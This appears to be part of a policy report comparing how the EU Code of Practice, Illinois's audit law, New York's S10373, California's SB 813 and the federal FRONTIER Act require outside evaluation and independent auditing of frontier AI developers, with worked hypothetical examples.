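| Score on cyber tests | 60 | 52 | 78 |
| Score on biology tests | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| New way to cause harm | – | None foreseen | Could attack a network with no human guiding it |
| Known differences from A | – | Smaller; same safeguards | New tools; acts alone for a day |
| Outside evaluation of cyber risk | Done | Exempt | Required |
| Outside evaluation of biological risk | Done | Exempt | Depends on the new tools |

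Model B can use the similar-safety exemption for both risks. The developer writes up B's scores, explains that the smaller model has the same safeguards and no new tools, and cites Model A as the reference.

Model C meets none of the criteria for cyber risk, so the developer must bring in outside evaluators. If it holds a public call for 20 business days and then gives the chosen team 20 more to test the model, the process takes at least eight weeks, although the call can run during training. If no qualified team applies, the developer may test the model without one. It should then be more cautious about a result just below one of its risk tiers than if an outside team had produced it.

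Biological risk is harder to settle. C knows no more biology than A, so it gets the same scores. But C can act alone for a day, so it might order materials or operate laboratory software, which A could not do. A careful developer would call that a materially different scenario and have C tested again, but one in a hurry might cite the unchanged scores to avoid retesting. The AI Office would see the justification in the developer's report, which might arrive only on release day, or up to 15 business days later if the Office allows a delay.

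### Outside evaluators after release

Signatories also promise to open a model to outside evaluators once it is on the market. They must give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, to its written reasoning where that exists, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from this requirement too, but a developer is not exempt because it says it found no suitable evaluators.

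This is closer to what California's working group meant by third parties. The evaluators apply on their own initiative, and the developer does not commission the tests. The developer may not retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as they respect limits such as leaving users' confidential data alone. The developer normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. SB 53's final text gives evaluators nothing similar. However, "adequate" is vague, and a developer could interpret it as three teams or thirty.

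These later tests can correct a judgement made before release, because a model that looked harmless in a four-week test may behave differently once customers connect it to their own software. At a meeting of signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed using information about how people use models to complement the earlier evaluations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

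### How the duty changed in drafting

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, was the broadest and vaguest. It asked developers to enable meaningful assessment by independent experts throughout a model's life, "as appropriate". The experts might test the model, review the developer's evidence or judge whether the safeguards were adequate. This covered more than model evaluation, but "as appropriate" would have made it hard to prove that a developer had done too little.

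By March 2025 the duty had become firmer. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, one of which dealt only with independent external assessors. Developers would obtain outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before releasing a model, unless they could show that it was safe enough not to need them. After release they would help outsiders explore the model further. The drafters had by then dropped performance indicators, which might have quantified what counted as enough, and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

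The final text of July 2025 has ten safety commitments, and none is specifically about outsiders. The duty to involve them before release moved to Appendix 3.5, and the duty to involve them after release moved to the measure on monitoring. Signatories have to follow the appendices too, so the move to an appendix matters little. The more important change is that outsiders now evaluate the model, whereas the March text would have had them assess its systemic risks more generally. An outside team can report that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but it has no guaranteed role in judging whether the company's estimate of the resulting danger is sound.

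Some of the details added in the final text make the duty easier to check. The AI Office can compare what a developer did with the figure of 20 business days, the list of qualifications and the tests for similar safety.

### Who signed, and what the Code can enforce

The Code is voluntary. In 2025 its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to outside evaluation. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty in return for signing, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose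 AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the Act. Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Such a developer could argue, as no signatory can, that its own staff tested the model as rigorously as any outsider would have. The wording of Article 55 doesn't rule out that argument, but the Commission would probably measure the developer's work against the Code, since the Code is the most detailed account of good practice available. Once a European technical standard exists, following it will create a legal presumption of compliance, unlike following the Code.

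The Code therefore binds signatories less than it appears to. The Commission can fine developers for breaching the Act, failing to supply information or refusing to give access to a model. A signatory that skips an outside evaluation breaks a promise in the Code. To fine it for that alone, the Commission would probably have to show that the remaining internal tests fell short of Article 55, which does not mention independence.

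Where the Commission can fine a developer, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports this limit. The company with $2 billion in revenue that risks $1 million per violation in California could be fined up to $60 million in the EU. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

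The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, shortly before enforcement began. The Commission had proposed it largely to delay and simplify the rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as employment. The consolidated text of the Act marks no changes to Articles 51, 52 or 92, so the threshold and the Commission's power to evaluate models stayed the same.

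### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before the duties took effect comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

During that first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it questioned developers and suggested improvements. It still prefers to begin that way. It could demand little, as became clear when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities worried European officials. The EU's cybersecurity agency depended on Anthropic to offer it access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, pointed out at the time that such access would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's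 *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Getting access took months, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September.

The Commission took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the Office, describes a change from the Office's earlier,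 very cooperative manner. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Such requests are a preliminary step that may or may not lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, Euronews reported that the EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test over lab incidents (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil society groups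 urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

The steps reported by then were questions and warnings, and the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall. That is not surprising after less than four months, but staffing may become a problem. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. They now have to read answers from more than 30 companies, as well as the reports that signatories file for each new model. Outside experts could help with the testing, but the Office's staff still have to choose the models, draft the requests and interpret the results.

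### Whether the duty grows with risk

The European scheme ties outside scrutiny to danger more closely than California's does, mainly because of the similar-safety exemption. California's requirements depend on a developer's sales, while a signatory in Europe has to find outside evaluators when a new model can do something dangerous that its predecessors could not. However, the exemption is based on how much the risk has changed, so a model as dangerous as a very dangerous predecessor needs no outside evaluation if the developer judged the predecessor's risk acceptable.

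Evaluations become somewhat more frequent as risk rises. A developer must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if an incident or a change in the model undermines its case for safety. Each update requires a new full assessment, which in principle involves outside evaluators again. The developer can skip any parts of the last assessment that are still valid, and it needs no six-monthly update if the model's abilities have not changed. This schedule suits fast-changing models better than the yearly audits that California considered.

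The depth of evaluators' access should also increase with risk, because the Code calls for access appropriate to the risk, but it sets no levels of access. When a model reaches its developer's highest tier of biological danger, the developer must apply the safeguards it planned for that tier. The Code does not require it to give evaluators more time or let them see more than before. The Code could have tied access to these tiers, since they are measurable and based on capability, and developers have to define them anyway.

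The required degree of independence does not increase with a model's risk. Evaluators must meet the same definition whether the model is the most dangerous or barely counts as a systemic risk, and the developer chooses them in both cases. The developer loses that choice only when the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92. An alert from the scientific panel can prompt such an evaluation, so Article 92 is the closest the scheme comes to stricter independence at higher risk, but the Commission does not have to act on an alert.

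On paper, the consequences do become more severe as risk rises. A signatory may not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and the Commission can go as far as a recall. But the developer makes the first judgement, using limits it set itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing rules using definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they need not disclose these as decisions. Her criticism is somewhat too broad, because signatories do have to justify their risk limits and keep a record of key decisions for the Office. It is strongest on disclosure to the public, which sees only a summary. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would let outsiders compare developers without dictating what developers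 choose. Hungary has suggested the more direct remedy of stationing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

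## Illinois requires annual independent audits, 2026

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first American law that makes large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year. California's legislature had twice drafted a similar requirement, but neither version took effect. The Illinois auditor checks the developer's compliance, mostly with rules that the developer wrote for itself, and the audit stays the same however dangerous the developer's models become.

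The bill, SB 315, passed easily. Senators replaced its entire text by amendment and passed it on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* gives the vote as 52 to 5. The House passed the bill unanimously on 27 May, as Varona (2026) reports in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, although the large developers would have preferred a federal framework, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Most of the text closely follows SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), Dunne writes that the three laws look intentionally coordinated.

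### Which developers, and from when

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California's enacted law uses the same two thresholds.

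The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that day, large frontier developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme. The duties to publish a frontier AI framework and have it audited begin on 1 January 2028, which Dougherty and the law firm Cooley both give as the date the law takes effect. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer around or after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

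The statute sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor and to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. Read literally, the statute would let a developer hire its first auditor in December 2028 and publish nothing until well into 2029.

Congress might override the law before then. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary of a pending federal bill lists SB 315 among the state laws the bill would displace. SB 315 itself lets a developer comply with a designated federal standard instead of the state's, but only if that standard also requires independent audits that are roughly as strict.

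### What the auditor must be and must report

The Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, although summaries by two law firms, one by Cooley and the other by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as covering the whole Act. Section 10 has much the same rules as SB 53 on frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of the risks from internal use, and misleading statements. The deadlines for reporting safety incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections. Checking incident reports is therefore not formally part of the audit, but an auditor might still find an incident that the developer hid from the state, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

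The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires a few former model evaluators could presumably qualify. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's result.

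The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a consulting contract from the year before does, and hoping to be hired again next year almost certainly does not. The developer can keep the same auditor indefinitely, and the auditor's staff can go to work for the developer the day after they sign the report. The Illinois penalties apply only to developers, whereas SB 1047 would have fined auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke its rules.

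The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act, but it may impose security precautions such as on-site review. The Act does not mention interviews or use of the model. An auditor could argue that she needs both, but the wording would support a developer that wanted to limit her to documents.

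The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Finally, it must identify the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the methods and information they used, and include the lead auditor's signature.

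The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting. Critics object that no such standards exist for frontier AI. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the complaint that the statute describes a profession that doesn't exist. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) points to the lack of licensing requirements, certification criteria and recognised oversight standards. Dougherty reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

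The critics are right that standards are missing, but TechNet's complaint would apply better to an adequacy assessment than to this audit. An auditor doesn't need a theory of biological risk to see that a test finished after the release date. Deciding when several small failures add up to a lack of substantial compliance does take judgement, and two firms could easily reach different conclusions.

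The profession also has until 2028 to develop. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California's new registry law will bar unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme for independent verification organizations, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Illinois, however, does not require its auditors to be licensed or registered.

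The Transparency Coalition, which favours audits, expects auditors to guard their reputations as accounting firms do. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. The example also weakens the Coalition's argument, because Andersen approved the books despite having a strong reputation to lose.

### One audit year

Larkspur, a hypothetical developer, used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its best model. Its revenue was $400 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, so it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. It must publish its framework that day, because the 90-day grace period applies only to the audit. Larkspur promises that its staff will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and that the head of safety will read the results and approve each release in writing.

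The audit requirement begins to apply to Larkspur on 31 March. In April it hires a firm that has long audited companies' computer security and recently recruited two former AI model evaluators. The firm and Larkspur confirm that neither owns any part of the other. They agree on a fixed fee that does not depend on the firm's findings.

Larkspur releases a new model on 10 May. The report it publishes that day states that its staff completed the biological tests and found no serious danger.

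Over the summer the auditors review Larkspur's records in a room at its offices, where they may take notes but not make copies. The test logs show that the last biological tests ended on 12 May, two days after the release. The head of safety had approved the release on partial results because she correctly expected that the remaining tests would change nothing. The auditors also review how the company makes such decisions and find that she can delay a release, but the chief executive can overrule her without giving a reason.

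The auditors deliver their report on 15 September. They conclude that Larkspur substantially complied with Section 10, but they list the early release as a material deviation and include the head of safety's explanation. They recommend that the release software block publication of a model until the tests are complete. In the section on internal controls, they describe the chief executive's power to overrule the head of safety.

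By 15 October Larkspur must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website, and send the redacted copy to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Larkspur blacks out the details of the biological tests and adds a note explaining why. It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report.

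The Attorney General, who alone can enforce the penalties, could now sue Larkspur for breaking its own framework. The suit might also cover the false statement in its release report, unless that statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. For Larkspur, $1 million is about 0.17% of revenue and might be less than a thorough audit costs, so the first fine alone would be a weak reason to hire an auditor. The embarrassment of being the only large developer without an audit report is probably a stronger one.

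Larkspur need not adopt the recommendation. It can leave its release software as it is and hire the same firm again in 2029.

Even so, the auditor has found a falsehood that would probably have gone unnoticed under California's law. The framework and the release report were consistent with each other, and only the test logs showed that one of them was false.

### When a weak framework passes

Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill and also described its main weakness. He told Dougherty that a developer might promise to do four things and do all four, and the auditor would confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

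The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, and an auditor can fault a developer that leaves one out. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. One subject is the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer sets these itself. Suppose a rival of Larkspur's decides that a model is dangerous only if it can guide a complete beginner, with no other help, to a finished biological weapon. A model could fall short of that and still save a trained biologist months of work on one. If the rival runs its test, records the result and releases the model, it gets a cleaner audit report than Larkspur, which tested for a more realistic danger but finished two days late.

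The Illinois Act has neither SB 1047's standard of reasonable care nor the clause in the July 2025 version of SB 53 that let an auditor consider whether a protocol was clear enough. It calls for recommendations on how to comply, which need not make a model any safer. The assessment of internal controls comes closest to an adequacy assessment, since it lets an auditor criticise an arrangement like the one at Larkspur, where the chief executive can overrule the head of safety. But the Act does not define internal controls, as DLA Piper notes, and a timid auditor could read the term narrowly.

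Defenders of the law can reply that an audited promise is much harder to break. Akerman, another law firm, observes that California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. In Illinois, a developer's staff will know that an auditor will compare the promise with the records. Cooley warns its clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and that regulators could use the reports as "roadmaps" to a company's failings. Because Cooley advises developers, its warning is decent evidence that they will take the audits seriously.

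Frameworks are also public, so a biologist who reads the rival's threshold can point out how little it would catch, and a journalist or customer can compare it with Larkspur's. Developers know more about their models than legislators do, so there is a case for letting them propose the rules and everyone else criticize them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 in this way, because acting too early could entrench ineffective rules and waiting could leave the public exposed. The American Enterprise Institute's October comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws also argues for starting with mandatory transparency, since detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. On that view, an audit is a natural addition because it tests a developer's commitments without the state having to write them.

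This reply is convincing about developers that make good promises and might be tempted to break them, but much weaker about those whose promises were poor from the start. Critics can embarrass the rival, but no Illinois official can order it to adopt a better threshold, and the auditor cannot fail it for having a bad one. Developers can also weaken their promises later. After its awkward first audit, Larkspur could amend its framework so that the head of safety may approve a release on partial results. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would then find nothing wrong with an early release. Publication has some value, but a company under enough commercial pressure may accept the criticism. Cooley's warning may even encourage developers to be vague, because investigators can do less with a promise that has no dates or numbers.

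Wisor calls the law "a huge step forward" and thinks the next step is for outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release.

### The same audit at every level of danger

Once a developer is above the two thresholds, its audit duty does not grow as its models become riskier. Suppose Larkspur publishes its first audit report in October 2028, and a month later releases a model that took twenty times as much computing power as its last one and can break into a well-defended company network without help. Illinois would not require an audit before the release or an extra one afterwards. Larkspur would have to hire an auditor at some point in 2029, as it would have anyway, and the public might not see the auditor's report until a year after the release. A developer that had signed the European Code of Practice would normally have had to let outside evaluators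 test the model for cyber risk before releasing it.

The audit also doesn't become deeper or more independent as a model's risk rises. The rules on competence, access and conflicts of interest are the same for a company whose only frontier model barely passes 10^26 operations as for one whose model has just shown real skill at designing pathogens. A company must report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours, but the incident doesn't trigger a new audit. A company with less than $500 million in revenue needs no auditor, however dangerous its models are, and a company whose revenue falls back below that threshold can stop hiring one.

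Fines can vary with the severity of a violation, but the maximum is higher for developers that have broken the law before. A repeat offender that makes a careless mistake with a harmless model could therefore face a higher maximum fine than a first-time offender that recklessly releases a dangerous one.

As in California, a developer may choose to promise more safeguards and outside testing at higher levels of danger. In Illinois, the auditor would then have more to check as the developer's models became more dangerous. But the Act does not require tiers. A framework "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a developer that prefers a short audit can set a single threshold.

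The state emergency agency can recommend changes to the Act in an annual report, the first due by 1 January 2029. It cannot itself change the thresholds or the frequency of audits.

### New York's S10373

Dougherty reports that New York's RAISE Act already requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under it, but Cooley finds no audit requirement in that law, and DLA Piper describes the Illinois requirement as the only one of its kind in the country. On 15 May 2026, about a week before the Illinois Senate voted, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed a bill, S10373, that would add a requirement for large frontier developers to engage a "third party verifier" each year. The bill would let the state see more than the Illinois law does but would make less public (New York State Senate, 2026). Its rules on who may serve as a verifier would start out looser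 than those in Illinois and become stricter in 2029.

| | Illinois law | New York bill S10373 |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider checks | The duties in Section 10, including the framework, and internal controls | Compliance with the framework, and whether the developer's redactions and its statements about risk hold up |
| Comment on an unclear framework | Not mentioned | Required |
| Who may do the work | Any competent firm without a financial interest | Until the end of 2028, any firm without a financial stake, with no test of competence; from 2029, only verifiers that the state has accredited, partly on their expertise |
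| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the developer publishes | A summary, which the verifier publishes |
| What the state can see | The redacted report | The full report, on request |
| Maximum penalties | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |

Accreditation would address several gaps in the Illinois rules. By July 2028, the New York office that administers the RAISE Act would have to set standards of expertise, decide how much access verifiers need, and specify what their reports must contain. It could withdraw accreditation from a poor verifier and bar a verifier's staff from going straight to work for a developer. Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, but a verifier could lose its right to work in New York, which would give it a reason to be strict that an Illinois auditor lacks.

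The verifier would also have to point out where a framework needs more clarity or detail. That would help against vague promises but do little about the rival's threshold in the earlier example, which is clear but set in the wrong place.

Like Illinois, New York would at first require one report a year from every large developer, regardless of how risky its models are. But the office would have to review its regulations annually and update them where necessary to reflect new scientific understanding of catastrophic risk. Those regulations would set the level of access, so the office could probably require deeper access for more dangerous models without new legislation, although the bill does not oblige it to do so.

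The New York bill went to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. It had not become law by 28 October, when the Transparency Coalition listed Illinois, California and Virginia as the states that had enacted AI audit measures that year. New York's two-year legislative term runs through December 2026, so a bill still in committee then would have to be reintroduced in January.

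## The federal proposal for tiers of audit and licensed verifiers, 2026

Illinois lets a developer hire any competent auditor, who mostly checks whether the developer kept its promises. On 23 July 2026, three Republican and three Democratic members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require a similar audit nationally and a stricter assessment for the largest companies. Those companies would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence, to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. The bill would also bar states from requiring such audits.

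### Licensed verifiers in California

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in February 2025. In an early version, private bodies called MROs would have certified AI systems. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* notes that certification might have protected a developer from liability in later lawsuits over a certified model. That would have given developers a good reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

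By summer 2026 the bill no longer offered this protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which a seven-member state commission would write two sets of standards, a minimum for complying with state law and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. To apply the advanced standards, the state would designate the most capable auditors as IVOs, which committee staff called "super-auditors".

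The committee also tried to explain why California kept proposing audits but never required them. Legislators had put audit clauses into SB 53 and into bills on companion chatbots and health care, but none of the clauses had become law. The committee cited a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said they wanted auditors to face consequences for misconduct. It inferred that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards.

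A licence would address much of that complaint, but the Chamber and TechNet also opposed SB 813. The Chamber argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for fields as different as health care and finance. It preferred established standards bodies, which take years to agree on standards. TechNet warned that California's scheme might conflict with an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

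The voluntary scheme that Governor Newsom signed into law on 9 September 2026 has no commission. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from a company it assesses, as long as the fees do not depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

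### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed making IVOs compulsory. The first title of their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act dealt with frontier models, while other parts covered subjects as varied as school curricula and liquid cooling. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire an IVO to check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The California committee adds that the IVO would have done this twice a year.

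The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have licensed the IVOs. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which had a budget of $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal salary.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* defends private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and better able to use the developers' own technologies. This is plausible, since private firms can hire faster and pay more. But the government would still need people who can judge a verifier's methods, which may be why the draft gave CAISI so much money.

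Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a heavily revised version of the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

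| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Who checks compliance with the framework | The IVO | Any competent auditor without a financial interest |
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no stated budget |
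| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Emergency power to halt a model | None | Yes |
| State laws displaced | Those aimed at AI model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

### Three tiers of developer

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

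The bottom tier covers every frontier developer, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California and Illinois, and doesn't require an outside assessor. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's uses and restrictions, any assessments of catastrophic risk that its framework called for, and how far a third party took part. It must also report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

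The middle tier covers "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have had more than $50 million in total revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. The audit clause closely follows the Illinois law, but it also entitles the auditor to speak to staff and examine the developer's systems, which the Illinois text leaves unclear.

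The new Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, including those of companies too small to need an IVO. The Under Secretary could therefore rule out a poor danger threshold, which no Illinois official can do.

The top tier covers "very large" frontier developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They must have the annual audit and also retain an IVO to assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

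The middle tier covers some companies that the state laws do not. A developer that earns $300 million a year is too small for the Illinois audit. But it would earn $900 million over three years, so it would need a federal audit if it had also spent $1 billion on AI.

Frameworks and annual audits would become compulsory a year after the bill became law. The top tier's extra duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on a client. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing a licence, so this duty would never start if no applicant qualified.

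### Equally dangerous models, different duties

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have each spent $12 billion on AI over the past 36 months. Each has trained a model that can break into a well-defended company network without help. The models are equally dangerous, but Alder has relied mostly on investors' money, while Birch and Cedar have paying customers.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
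|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $40 million | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| Report on each new model | Required | Required | Required |
| Framework and annual compliance audit | Not required | Required | Required |
| Adequacy assessment by an IVO | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Alder can release its model without letting any outsider examine it, as long as its report doesn't claim that one did. Birch's auditor checks whether Birch ran the security tests it promised. The auditor doesn't have to ask whether those tests could have revealed the danger, whereas Cedar's IVO must ask this about Cedar's tests.

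Congressman Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, praised the bill for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". But the bill also requires a developer to meet a revenue test, so Alder's low sales exempt it despite the $12 billion. A spending test alone would put all three companies in the top tier. If Alder earned another $11 million, it would have to hire an auditor within 90 days, even though its model would be no more dangerous.

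The gap at the bottom is probably small, because few companies can spend $1 billion on AI and earn less than $50 million in three years. A well-funded research start-up could, though. The gap between Birch and Cedar seems more serious. Because the revenue figure covers 36 months, a fast-growing company could have one of the most capable models in the world for a year or more before it reached $5 billion.

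The Under Secretary could not close either gap by regulation, because the bill lets the official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill also requires a review at least every two years, with the aim of covering the developers that pose catastrophic risk and no others. The factors to weigh include gains in efficiency, which usually mean that a dangerous model needs less compute than before. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be as dangerous as Cedar's, the Under Secretary would have to find that the threshold was too high but could not lower it until Congress acted.

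There is a case for allowing only increases in the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will pass 10^26 operations, and a fixed threshold would cover more and more companies that pose little danger. A ban on decreases also assures small developers that an official will not suddenly bring them under the Act. But an official who could also lower the threshold could still raise it to exempt those companies that pose little danger.

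### How an IVO gets and keeps its licence

A firm that wants a licence must send the Under Secretary a plan. The plan must describe the firm's tests and methods, how the firm will keep them up to date, recommend fixes and check that the developer makes them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary may license the firm only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, can advise on the decision.

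The Under Secretary must revoke a firm's licence if the firm departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or lets its methods become obsolete. The firm also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have lacked adequate safeguards, unless the firm shows that it reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out.

That exception gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems. An IVO that approved a careless developer could lose its licence, whereas an Illinois auditor that did the same may hope to be hired again. An IVO might overreact by listing every conceivable weakness, which would protect its licence but make the important ones harder to identify.

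Independence will be hard to achieve. The developer chooses the IVO, and Franklin expects the bill to cover only a "handful of companies". A specialist firm would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry while earning most of its income from a few AI companies. The bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It also asks the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the IVOs are independent. Anthropic went further in a policy framework quoted by the California committee and suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators need not depend on any one developer.

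### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

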